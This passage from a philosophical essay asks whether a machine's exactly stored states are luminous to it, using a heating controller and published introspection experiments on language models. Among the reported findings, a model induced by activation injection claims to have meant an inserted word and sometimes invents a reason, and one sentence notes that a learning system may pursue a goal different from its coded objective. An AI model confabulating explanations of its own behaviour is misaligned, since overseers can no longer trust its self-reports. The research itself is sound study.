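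It is also doubtful that the controller qualifies. Johnson argues that the account suits self-knowledge better than perception because the perceptual system stands between the world and a person's beliefs and can produce the same output from different causes, while nothing like it stands between a person and her own pain. But the wire from R to W stands between the state and its record, and a short circuit could put the same 1 into W as a correct copy does. By Johnson's test, the controller's access to R therefore looks more like eyesight than like knowing that one is in pain.

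### Counting R, W or both as the machine

So far "the controller" has meant the whole device. Suppose it is six in the morning, the sensor reads 15 °C, R holds 1, and the snapped wire has left W at 0. What the machine knows in this case depends on which parts we count as the machine. The table uses the external definition, under which a component knows whatever its local state guarantees.

| Parts counted as the machine | Local state | Knows that R holds 1? | What it does with the value |
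|---|---|---|---|
| R alone | 1 | yes | nothing |
| W alone | 0 | no | leaves the furnace off |
| R and W | 1 and 0 | yes | leaves the furnace off |

If the subject is R alone, it is on the safe side of the dilemma, because nothing can come between R and itself. W alone is on the other side, since R would be as separate from the subject as another machine's register. The subject should be R and W together, because the condition is that *one's* register holds 1, and R does no reading by itself.

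On the external definition, the pair knows that R holds 1 even though the furnace stays off in a cold house. It also knows that its copy has failed, because R and W hold different values and both are part of its local state. But nothing in the device responds to this difference, so if knowledge is supposed to help explain what a machine does, the pair's knowledge doesn't do so here. Williamson's link between belief and reasoning supports the same conclusion, because the branch relies on W and so doesn't use the fact that R holds 1 as a premise.

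An engineer could add a circuit that compares R with W and sounds an alarm when they differ. But that circuit's wires could also snap. More checks make an unnoticed fault rarer but still possible, and if each new check is counted as part of the device, the question of what reads it remains.

### Leaving out the broken machines

The argument from exactness assumed that the cases include only controllers whose parts work. This restriction is reasonable in principle, since Williamson allows a defender to exclude creatures without concepts. But it would be cheating if "works" meant that W matches R. That would be like making it luminous that it is raining by considering only people whose beliefs about the rain are correct.

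The defender needs to describe a working controller without mentioning that W matches R. Suppose the copy is reliable whenever the chip gets at least 2.7 volts (an invented figure), and "working" means that the wires are whole and the supply meets that threshold. That W then matches R is a fact about electronics, not a stipulation. Restricting the claim to working systems also helps the controller more than it would help people. The woman on the cold morning is healthy, so leaving out broken minds wouldn't make feeling cold luminous for her.

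But faulty controllers are still similar to working ones, even if the claim leaves them out. A controller with a supply of 2.701 volts copies correctly, but it could easily have received 2.699 volts, in which case W might have kept a 1 from the previous second after R had changed to 0. If so, its belief at 2.701 volts isn't safe, and it doesn't know what R holds even though every part of it works. The copy seemed to remove the need for a margin for error, but the supply voltage still needs one. We could claim luminosity only for controllers well inside the limits, say above 3 volts. That is fair, since engineers do build in such margins, but the result is narrower than the definition of luminosity requires.

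Williamson's remark that his cases are "physically and psychologically feasible" doesn't justify this restriction. It describes the cases he needs for his counterexample without excluding others, and a snapped wire is certainly feasible. If the faulty controller is a possible subject, then R's holding 1 is not luminous for machines in general, and only the claim about well-built controllers with spare power remains.

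### Exact storage in a language model

A snapped wire leaves a value in the machine that the machine can't use. Large programs contain many such values even when nothing is broken. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, computing each piece by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. The computer stores each of these numbers exactly, as R stores its bit. If the activations count as part of the model's local state, the external definition implies that the model knows all of them. Whether the model can correctly answer questions about them is a separate question.

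Much of the recent work on this question follows an experiment that Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, first published in October 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known state into a model and then asked the model about it. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activations on the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, a vector v, represents the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, changed the activation h at one layer to h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

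Lindsey counts an answer as introspective only if it is accurate and would have been different if the state had been different. The state must also not influence the answer through text the model has already written, since anyone could read that text. Finally, the model must represent the fact about its state before reporting it. A model with an impulse to write "love" might complete the phrase "I am thinking about" with that word without registering anything about itself. In terms of the dilemma, this last requirement means that the reading must be separate from the state. Lindsey doesn't show such a reading directly, but he argues that a yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence of it, because an impulse to talk about bread doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

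Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then Anthropic's most capable models, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the company's released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same concepts did not make the models answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". In many failed trials the model reported nothing unusual, though the concept sometimes affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one model denied detecting an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

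Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models also use stored activations when nobody mentions injections. He put an irrelevant word such as "bread" into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident and apologised. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often claimed to have meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. He also tried adding a random other concept, to control for the mere presence of an injection. The model's answer thus depended on a record of its earlier state, much as the branch depends on W, and altering that record could change the answer.

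### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose activations anyone can inspect, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections and Llama between 4.3% and 31.7%. Neither model reported a thought in trials without an injection. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of trials for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

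Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while right ones could take around 43. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it still detected injections about as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual without noticing what it is, and then guess.

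Detecting a disturbance without identifying it would be like a routine reporting that register R has changed without reporting what it holds. Having disturbed activations is different from having the concept of bread in them, and evidence of access to one is not evidence of access to the other. Even the access to the disturbance is shaky. At one layer and strength that Lederman and Mahowald regard as good, the injected Qwen model answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

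Some apparent detection may be a general bias towards answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injection shifted small models towards "yes" almost exactly as much for a factual question with the answer "no" as for the question about injected thoughts. This held in all 40 combinations of layer and strength tested, so small models seem simply to become more agreeable. Lederman and Mahowald found little of this bias in Qwen, so the result doesn't carry over to the large models, but it shows why a "yes" alone is weak evidence of detection.

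*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes how Hahami and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no question. They disturb the activations for one sentence out of several and ask the model which sentence it was, so a tendency to answer "yes" doesn't help.

### When the signal is there and the answer is no

The closest parallel to the snapped wire is an experiment in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only through stored results from earlier in the conversation. With a plain question, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the model's answers gave almost no sign of detection.

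The researchers also used a technique that converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in some late layers, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. So the model contained the information in a form that could have produced the right answer, but the final layers suppressed it. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without one. The same document lowered the accuracy of the larger model Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

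The stored results also carried information about which concept had been injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, and the researchers recovered up to 1.66 bits from the model's late layers. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. The same objection applies to R. If R still holds 1, the value has persisted, but whether the controller registers it depends on what happens next.

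Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of what happens next in another model, Gemma3-27B. They found components that push the model towards "no" by default, and components in earlier layers that suppress these when a thought is injected. If the suppression is strong enough, the model reports an injection. Weakening the model's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection as with one.

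Given these results, a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks access. A model that answers correctly after reading an explanatory document may already have been in a position to know. The improvement that Macar and colleagues obtained by editing the model is weaker evidence that the original model was in that position, because an edited model is arguably a different subject. Similarly, mending the controller's wire wouldn't show that the broken controller had been in a position to know. But the models miss many injections on all of these measures, so having a concept in their activations is very unlikely to be luminous for them.

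Exact storage wouldn't protect such a condition from Williamson's argument either. One such condition is that the concept of bread is in one's activations with a strength of at least 2. The strength can rise from 0 to 2 in steps of a hundredth, with every value stored exactly, but Lindsey found that models tend to miss weak injections. A model that could barely notice a strength of 2 would be almost as inclined to report the concept at 1.99, so it would be in the same position as the woman on the cold morning.

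Some researchers doubt that models detect their inner states in particular. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, whose paper Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss, found that models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input text. The models may simply be detecting that something is odd. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It cites a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But it also cites work by Song and colleagues in which a model's stated judgments about grammar tracked its own sentence probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. This was so even though a model computes its own probabilities every time it runs.

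For most of these stored values, the people running the experiment have better access than the model does. They can read any activation to the last digit because they have written a routine that fetches and displays it. The model has no such routine for its own activations, even though it computes them on every run.

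## What the register tells the machine about the world

Someone who can read a model's activations exactly still has to find out how they relate to a concept such as bread. Lindsey relied on a correlation between activations and a word he had given the model. The 1 in R likewise carries information about the room because it correlates with the temperature. A 1 that appeared regardless of the temperature would be no use for heating a house. If the controller's access to R gives it anything worth having, it does so through this correlation.

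### Information without an interpreter

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, treats information as something that was in the world before there were minds to interpret it, though many people think of it as something a mind reads into signals. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so if and only if the probability of its being so is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. (He also allows for what the receiver already knows, which we can ignore for the controller.) A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if its reading makes that certain. It follows that false information isn't information. Halpern and Moses likewise require that whatever a processor knows be true.

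Dretske also requires the connection to be lawful. His thermometer reads 72 °F, which is the temperature of his room and, by coincidence, of yours. The thermometer carries information about his room, because it would not read 72 °F if his room were at another temperature, but it carries none about yours. Likewise, if the house next door is cold whenever the controller's house is, but only by coincidence, R carries no information about the house next door.

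Requiring a probability of 1 is strict, and Dretske gives several reasons for it. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that the room is cold and that the window is open, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that both are so. Copying would also lose information. If W indicates R's value with probability 0.91, and R indicates the state of the room with the same probability, the probability that the room is cold given W can fall to about 0.83, even though each link meets the threshold. Any threshold below 1 would also be arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, knowing its contents is not enough to know that a ball drawn from it is red.

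Engineers reached much the same idea while trying to build robots that react quickly. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, thought that deducing facts from stored logical formulas was often too slow for this. In their theory of situated automata, a machine is a set of locations, such as registers, whose values change over time. A "world" is one complete history of those values, and the designer specifies which worlds are possible. A location has the information that p, in a given world at a given time, if p is true at every possible world and time at which the location has the same value.

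This is nearly the external definition of knowledge, with a location in place of a component, so the proof that luminous means local applies to it. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) point out in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* that knowledge defined by correlation can obey the usual laws of the logic of knowledge even if the machine stores no formulas.

Under their definition, a register can also lose information. R holds 1 whether the reading is 15 °C or 17.9 °C, so a value of 1 carries at most the information that the room is under 18 °C. Rosenschein and Kaelbling call this kind of mapping a form of forgetting.

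### A sensor that sticks

Suppose first that the sensor never errs, and that the room never crosses 18 °C between when the program sets R and when it reaches the branch. Then, at the branch, the room is under 18 °C exactly when R holds 1. On Williamson's way of counting conditions, "R holds 1" and "the room is under 18 °C" are the same condition described in two ways. So if R's value is luminous for the controller, the room's being cold is too. Berker's verdict that outside temperature isn't luminous doesn't apply here, because we have assumed that the sensor is exact.

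Now suppose the sensor can stick. In the last two rows of the table, it keeps giving an old reading whatever happens to the room.

| Situation | Room | Sensor reading | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cold room, working sensor | 15 °C | 15 °C | 1 |
| B: warm room, working sensor | 21 °C | 21 °C | 0 |
| C: warm room, sensor stuck low | 21 °C | 17 °C | 1 |
| D: cold room, sensor stuck high | 15 °C | 21 °C | 0 |

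If only A and B are possible, the controller knows in A that the room is cold. If C is also possible, the controller no longer knows this, because R holds 1 in both A and C, so its state in A doesn't guarantee that the room is cold. The room can therefore be cold without the controller knowing it, so this condition is not luminous. On the external definition, the controller still knows in both A and C that R holds 1.

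If we add D instead of C, R holds 1 only in A, so the controller still knows in A that the room is cold. But the room is also cold in D, where the controller doesn't know it, so this condition isn't luminous either. The controller therefore loses only luminosity if the sensor can miss the cold, but it loses all knowledge that the room is cold if the sensor can report cold in a warm room.

Oddly, C changes what the controller knows in A, where the sensor is working perfectly and nothing in the house is different. The sensor still reads 15 °C, R and W still hold 1, and the furnace still runs. Rosenschein and Kaelbling accept this consequence. They say that the information in a state is relative to constraints on the rest of the system, and that the more constrained the rest is, the more a designer can deduce from a given state.

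Even a sensor that never sticks has a tolerance. If its reading can be off by up to half a degree, R holding 1 guarantees only that the room is under 18.5 °C. The controller can know this weaker fact when R holds 1, but the fact isn't luminous, because the room can be at 18.2 °C while the sensor reads 18.6 °C and R holds 0. No limit on the room's temperature matches R exactly, because R can hold either value when the room is between 17.5 °C and 18.5 °C.

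### Which failures count

Nearly every instrument could fail somehow, so Dretske's definition seems to imply that hardly any signal carries information. He answers that we have to hold some circumstances fixed, which he calls channel conditions, and set the probability of their failing at 0. When we ask what a voltmeter's needle indicates, for example, we assume that its spring hasn't weakened and that no prankster is interfering with it. If a working sensor is a channel condition, then situation C is irrelevant, and R does carry the information that the room is cold.

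He admits that there is something arbitrary or pragmatic about which conditions are stable enough to qualify, but he thinks the same is true of knowledge. If every logical possibility counted, nobody would know anything. His view seems right for a sensor that sticks once in ten thousand years but much less convincing for one that sticks every other winter.

Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, argues that channel conditions don't solve the problem even if we allow them. We can assume that a doorbell's wires are intact, but a ring still doesn't guarantee a visitor, because children sometimes press the button and run away. Similarly, someone may put a cold drink next to the controller's sensor. This is an ordinary event even when the sensor works perfectly, and it would be hard to justify giving it a probability of 0.

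Suppes objects in *Probability and information* that Dretske describes an idealised world rather than the real one. A Geiger counter gives some false alarms and misses some particles, but it would be absurd to conclude that it conveys no information. Scientists report measurements with standard errors because they can never eliminate all error. Dretske had said that an attendant who consults a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replies that the attendant could know at most the gauge's reading.

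Applied to the controller, Suppes's remark supports the same distinction as the stuck sensor case, between the reading and what the reading is about. He also doubts whether the attendant knows even the reading, since a person's expectations affect what she perceives. That doubt doesn't apply to the controller, because a copy instruction has no expectations, although the controller's wires can break.

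### The same reading in two buildings

Following Suppes, we can let the sensor make errors and ask how likely the room is to be cold when R holds 1. Suppose R holds 0 in 1% of the moments when the room is cold and 1 in 1% of the moments when it is warm. Identical controllers run in a draughty house, where the room is under 18 °C half of the time, and in a bakery, where it is under 18 °C only 1% of the time. The table gives the counts over 10,000 ticks in each building.

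| | House | Bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks when the room is cold | 5,000 | 100 |
| R holds 1 and the room is cold | 4,950 | 99 |
| Ticks when the room is warm | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| R holds 1 and the room is warm | 50 | 99 |
| All ticks when R holds 1 | 5,000 | 198 |
| Probability that the room is cold when R holds 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

If the room is cold a fraction p of the time, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that it is cold when R holds 1 is 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)). This is 0.99 when p is 0.5 and 0.50 when p is 0.01.

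The two controllers have the same circuit and the same sensor. When R holds 1, both copy the 1 into W and run the furnace, and their access to R is equally exact. But in the house, a 1 means the room is almost certainly cold, while in the bakery, half of the 1s occur when the room is already warm.

On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that the room is cold only if the probability of cold, given the signal, is 1, so R doesn't carry that information in either building. On Scarantino's definition, a signal carries information about something whenever it changes the probability of that thing, relative to some background data. He separates the size of this change from the resulting probability, and measures the change by the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. In the house, R raises the probability of cold from 0.5 to 0.99, a change of about 1 bit.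 In the bakery, R raises it from 0.01 to 0.50, a change of about 5.6 bits. So R carries more information about the cold in the bakery, even though it is a less reliable guide there. Scarantino's full account of what a signal conveys includes both the change and the resulting probability, and R stores neither.

A defender cannot make the claim luminous by weakening "the room is cold" to "the room is probably cold" if the possible situations include both buildings. The controller's state is the same in each, but the weaker claim is true in the house and doubtful in the bakery, so the controller knows the probability no better than it knows the temperature.

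The controller can't work out how likely a 1 is to be right just by counting its 1s. It would count 5,000 in the house and 198 in the bakery, so it could tell the two buildings apart. But a perfect sensor in a room that is cold for 198 ticks out of 10,000 would produce the same count as the bakery, where only half of the 1s are right. The order of the 1s might help, since real rooms don't get cold for a single second and then warm up again. But to use the order, the controller would need information about how rooms cool, and this doesn't come from R either.

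### What a designer can prove

For a machine that somebody designed, there is a reply to all this. We don't have to leave the correlation to luck, because a designer can prove that it holds. Rosenschein and Kaelbling show how to derive a machine for which there is such a proof. The designer states what each input means, what each internal state is supposed to mean, what is true at the start and how the world changes from one moment to the next. When the machine has input u and is in state v, its next state is:

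rep( next( M_in(u) ∩ M(v) ) )

M_in(u) is what the input guarantees, M(v) is what the current state guarantees, and ∩ means that both hold. "next" gives what must then be true one moment later, and "rep" picks the stored value that best represents it.

This invented example fits their formula. Suppose that the sensor often gives no reading, and that the room never loses more than half a degree in a minute. The controller has another register, L, which is meant to hold a lower limit on the room's temperature. If the reading is u and L holds v, the room is at least as warm as the larger of the two, and a minute later it can be at most 0.5 degrees below that. The program therefore replaces L's value with max(u, v) − 0.5, or with v − 0.5 if there is no reading. After a reading of 20 °C and then no more, L goes through 19.5, 19.0, 18.5 and 18.0. Four minutes after its last reading, the controller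 thus still has the information that the room is at least 18 °C.

The proof that L is right is by induction. L is empty at the start, so nothing in it can be false. If L's limit and the reading are both correct now, the new limit is correct a minute later. Rosenschein and Kaelbling prove the same for every machine built according to the formula. They also wrote a prototype compiler, Ruler, which takes rules describing the environment, does the deduction in advance and produces a circuit.

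This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that the meaning of a machine's state is always a matter of interpretation. It is a theorem that L's limit is correct, but only given the designer's assumptions. The induction step needs the reading to be true, so it fails if the sensor is stuck. It also needs the description of the world to claim no more than is true. If somebody leaves the bakery door open and the room loses three degrees in a minute, L is wrong, although the program has worked as intended. The circuit also has to do what its description says, which fails in the earlier case of the snapped wire.

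Proofs are also harder when the assumptions are about probabilities. If one location guarantees p and another guarantees q, the two together guarantee both, but Rosenschein and Kaelbling note that probable information does not combine this way. In the house, R's holding 1 makes it 0.99 probable that the room is cold. Suppose the controller has a second sensor that errs independently, once in 10,000 readings. If it indicates a warm room while R holds 1, the probability that the room is cold falls to about 0.01. So a designer who has proved something about R can't just pass the result on to whoever designs the rest of the machine. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's remedy was to have the designer assert limits on certain probabilities given only part of the machine's state, and these limits are also assumptions about the world.

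Even a perfect proof would belong to the designer, because Ruler does its reasoning before the machine runs and the circuit it produces contains none of the steps. One could store the proof in the controller's memory, but it would then be one more state of the machine, and it would apply to the actual room only if its premises were true there.

A defender can answer that the controller doesn't need the proof. Dretske thinks frogs and dogs know things without being able to justify them, and on his account a belief counts as knowledge if the right information caused it, whether or not the believer knows the channel is sound. If this is right, and if the controller has beliefs, its ignorance about its sensor doesn't prevent it from knowing that the room is cold. But its knowledge of the room would still depend on something it can't check by reading R.

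In the designer's model, the sensor works in every possible situation, so "my sensor is working" is a constant condition, and the controller knows it only in the trivial way that it knows every unproved theorem. If the model includes situations in which the sensor fails, the condition is no longer constant, but R on its own never guarantees it. The second sensor would help a little. If the two sensors measure the same air and disagree about whether it is under 18 °C, the controller's state guarantees that at least one of them is wrong, and no single register contains that fact about the machine. If they agree, both may still be wrong.

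## Whether a stored value amounts to a belief, a goal or a reason to act

Even a sensor that never failed would not by itself give the controller a belief. The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature, but nobody thinks a thermometer believes the room is cold or wants to warm it. So something besides its correlation with the cold must make the 1 stored in R a belief or a goal. Philosophers have looked for this further condition inside the machine, in its behaviour and in its surroundings. Where the condition lies matters for luminosity, because a machine that reads its registers exactly may still lack exact access to what it believes.

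### The right token in the right role

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that having a belief means having a symbol in one's head, a token, that has the belief's content and does what beliefs do. Having a goal also means having a token, but the token plays a different role. Anna can believe that the room is warm or want it to be warm, and on Fodor's view both involve a token that means "the room is warm". She leaves the heater off if the token works as a belief, but if it works as a goal, she turns the heater on until she believes that the room is warm.

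R fits neither description well. It changes with the room's temperature, as a belief should, but it also starts the furnace without help from any other state, as an order would. We could translate a 1 in R as "the room is cold" or as "heat the room", and either translation would fit everything the controller does.

An engineer can separate these two roles by adding a register G, which the owner sets with a switch. The program then runs the furnace only if W and G both hold 1.

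| Situation | R | G | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room, owner at home | 1 | 1 | on |
| Warm room, owner at home | 0 | 1 | off |
| Cold room, owner on holiday | 1 | 0 | off |

R is now more like a belief, since it follows the temperature and has different effects depending on what the owner wants. G is more like a goal, because it stays the same when the room warms up and determines what the machine does about the cold. But it is a very thin goal, because if the furnace broke, the controller would go on sending the same signal, while a person who wanted a warm room would fetch a blanket. Perhaps the controller's goal is only that the furnace should run whenever R holds 1. Similarly, the objective that engineers code into a learning system can differ from the goal the system ends up pursuing.

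Of the views considered here, Fodor's gives the most support to the idea that a machine could know its beliefs by reading its registers, because on his view a belief is the kind of thing a register can hold. But reading the value still isn't enough. When the owner is at home in a cold house, R and G both hold 1. One is a belief and the other a goal only because of how the program uses them, so reading either value doesn't show which it is.

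### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy claims that even a thermostat can have beliefs. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat doesn't need to store any sentences. "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, and we use it to describe a state of the machine.

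Ascribing beliefs to a machine would be too easy if any assignment of sentences to its states were allowed, so McCarthy lists tests for a good assignment. The machine's beliefs should be mostly consistent, change sensibly over time and include obvious consequences of one another. They should also make its behaviour look like an attempt to reach its goals. McCarthy prefers the assignment with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for the behaviour, which ensures that stones have none.

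McCarthy concedes that we can understand thermostats perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he ascribes them partly to provoke. But he thinks doing so helps when something goes wrong. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold upstairs, or another mistakenly believed that the hot-water tank was cold. Neither did, and the fault turned out to be a stuck valve.

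McCarthy also says that the thermostat has no introspective beliefs. It can believe that the room is too hot, but it doesn't believe that it believes this. His preference for ascribing few beliefs suggests the same about the controller. The belief that the room is cold explains why the furnace runs, and adding a belief that R holds 1 would explain nothing more. So on McCarthy's account the controller probably has a belief about the room and none about its register. This counts against the argument from exactness, which needed W's holding 1 to be a belief about R.

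A different machine could pass the test. McCarthy imagined a heating system that would know whether its actions had succeeded and report its own failures. If a controller had the alarm that sounds when R and W differ, a belief about its registers would help explain what it did.

### Concluding something from what one doesn't believe

A machine can also use its own state to find out what information it lacks. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), McCarthy argues that a robot will often have to conclude that it can't answer a question from its memory and must look elsewhere. For example, a robot that doesn't have a shop's opening hours in its memory should phone the shop. McCarthy uses the term "introspective knowledge" for what a robot learns by observing its own information, and adds that programs with much of it did not yet exist.

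Robert Moore developed autoepistemic logic for this kind of reasoning. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, describes it as ordinary logic, with its "and", "or" and "not", plus one symbol, L. LP means "I believe that P", and it is true of an agent exactly when P is in the agent's set of beliefs. The agent is ideally rational, so its set contains LP for every P that it believes, "not LP" for every P that it doesn't, and everything that follows logically. Belief is therefore luminous for Moore's agent by definition, as R's value was on the external definition of knowledge.

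In his best-known example, Moore believes he has no elder brother, although he need not have any direct evidence for this. He reasons that if he had one, he would know, and he doesn't know of any. Let P be "I have an elder brother". The next table shows what Moore's agent concludes from different premises.

| Premises | Is P among its beliefs? | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| None about brothers | no | I don't believe that I have an elder brother |
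| If P, then LP | no | I don't have an elder brother |
| If P, then LP; and P | yes | I have an elder brother |

In the second row, the agent does not believe P, so it believes "not LP". By the premise, if P were true, LP would be true as well, so P is false. In the third row, the agent has learned about a brother and gives up its earlier conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so logicians call Moore's kind of reasoning nonmonotonic.

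With perfect access to its own beliefs, the agent can reach only the conclusion in the first row, which is about itself. To reach a conclusion about its family, it also needs the premise that it would have heard of an elder brother if there were one. Most people can rely on this premise because parents tend to mention an elder brother. A foundling could search her memory just as well but would not be justified in assuming it. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, credit Moore with noticing that premises of this kind differ from ordinary rules of thumb. "Birds normally fly" is about birds, whereas "if this bird couldn't fly, I would know" is about how complete one's own information is.

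With a different premise, reasoning from one's own beliefs can be circular. Suppose the agent accepts "if I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one". It can consistently have no belief about a brother. It can also consistently believe that it has one, because it can correctly observe that it holds this belief and infer from the premise that the brother exists. It has no other reason to believe in him.

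The controller needs a premise of the same sort. When R holds 0, the controller may only conclude that the room isn't cold if R would have held 1 in a cold room. That condition is false if the sensor has stuck at a high reading.

It is also harder for a program to establish that it lacks a belief than to read a stored value. Suppose a database contains the sentences "Tom is my parents' son", "Tom was born in 1980" and "I was born in 1985". A search for "I have an elder brother" finds nothing, though the three sentences imply it. Moore's ideal agent believes everything its premises imply, so it would not miss this, but a real program needs time to work out the consequences. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* describes a program that solves the brother problem in real time, with a special treatment of "now", since time passes while the agent reasons. A program that takes a minute to establish that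 it knows of no brother may have been told about one during that minute.

### A belief that no register holds

In Tom's case, the belief can be derived from what the program has stored. Daniel Dennett thinks there can be beliefs that can't be derived this way. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins 1986) opens with Dennett's example, in which the designer of a chess program complains that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because an opponent can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program means "I should get my queen out early". The program might score positions by how many squares its pieces can reach, and the queen can reach more squares than any other piece.

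For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires insofar as ascribing them is a good way of predicting what it does. If he is right, someone who printed out the program's whole memory in the middle of a game would not find the belief about the queen there, and would do better to watch twenty games. The program would also have to learn about this belief by studying its own games, as an opponent does.

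Fodor answers that a belief can cause behaviour only if something explicitly represents its content, so the designer was speaking loosely. This may well be right about the chess program, whose scoring rule explains its moves without any reference to openings. It is less convincing as a general rule, because people act on many things they have probably never put into words, such as that the floor of the next room will hold their weight.

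The two views also give different answers for the controller. Suppose an electrician reverses a connection by mistake, so that with G at 1 the furnace runs when R holds 0 and stops when R holds 1. R still tracks the cold perfectly. If we go by the token, when R holds 1 the controller believes that the room is cold but wrongly stops the furnace. If we go by behaviour, it might want a warm room and be wrong about the temperature, or it might be right about the temperature and want a cold room. McCarthy allows that beliefs and goals may need to be defined together, and here we can't choose the belief without also choosing the goal. An exact reading of R is compatible with all these descriptions.

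### The same register in another place

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that belief depends partly on the world outside the believer. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water isn't H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, a person on Earth and her double have the same inner states, but she has beliefs about water and her double has beliefs about the other liquid. In Burge's example, a person's belief depends on how other people use a word. A patient believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only joints. If he had grown up, with the same body, among people who also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, he would have had a different belief, and it could have been true.

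Dennett gives a version for machines. An American vending machine enters a certain state whenever somebody inserts a quarter. Its owner ships it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, and uses it to sell drinks there. At some point that state comes to indicate the Panamanian coin instead of the quarter, although nobody has touched the mechanism. The controller's chip was in the same situation when it moved from the house to the water tank.

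If the possible cases include both the house and the tank, believing that the room is cold is not a condition local to the controller, because R and W can be the same in both places. By the proof that a luminous condition must be local, this condition isn't luminous, even on the definition of knowledge most generous to machines. The condition that R is in the run state is still luminous on that definition.

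Burge's self-verifying thoughts partly solve the problem, because each takes its content from the thought it contains and so is true on either planet. Similarly, a controller that reported "I believe whatever R now represents" would always be right, assuming it has beliefs at all. But this report would not help decide whether to call a heating engineer or a pump repairer. Under externalism, the machine can repeat its belief accurately but cannot tell it from the belief it would have had elsewhere.

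### What the controller uses as a premise

Williamson's account of outright belief, as willingness to use something as a premise, avoids some of these disputes. With G added, the controller does something closer to practical reasoning than before, since it needs two premises to reach its conclusion. We can write out its reasoning in two ways:

- The room is cold, and the owner wants heating, so run the furnace.
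- R holds 1, R holds 1 only if the room is cold, and the owner wants heating, so run the furnace.

The first version fits better, because nothing in the controller corresponds to the second version's premise linking the register to the room. Williamson's account therefore supports what McCarthy's preference for few beliefs suggested, that if the controller believes anything when R holds 1, it believes something about the room. The account also suggests that the reason to run the furnace is the cold, and that R's holding 1 is at most a sign of the cold.

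The controller relies on its premise just as much in the bakery, where a 1 is right only half the time, as in the house. People are usually more careful. De Rizzo reports Williamson's example of Lottie, who thinks it very probable that her lottery ticket will lose but, like Billy with his bag of balls, doesn't rely on it.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) sets a higher standard for artificial agents, under which a belief should guide what the agent does and also serve as an unconditional premise in its further reasoning. A working hypothesis doesn't meet this standard, because the agent explores its consequences only to decide what to check. A language model doesn't meet it just by writing that a program has a security flaw, since it may write the opposite when prompted differently. The controller does very little further reasoning in which R could be a premise. If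 it ran a large office building and also used the same reading to close the windows, delay a delivery of plants and warn the night porter, it would be much more natural to call the reading a belief that the building is cold.

### Whether belief is luminous

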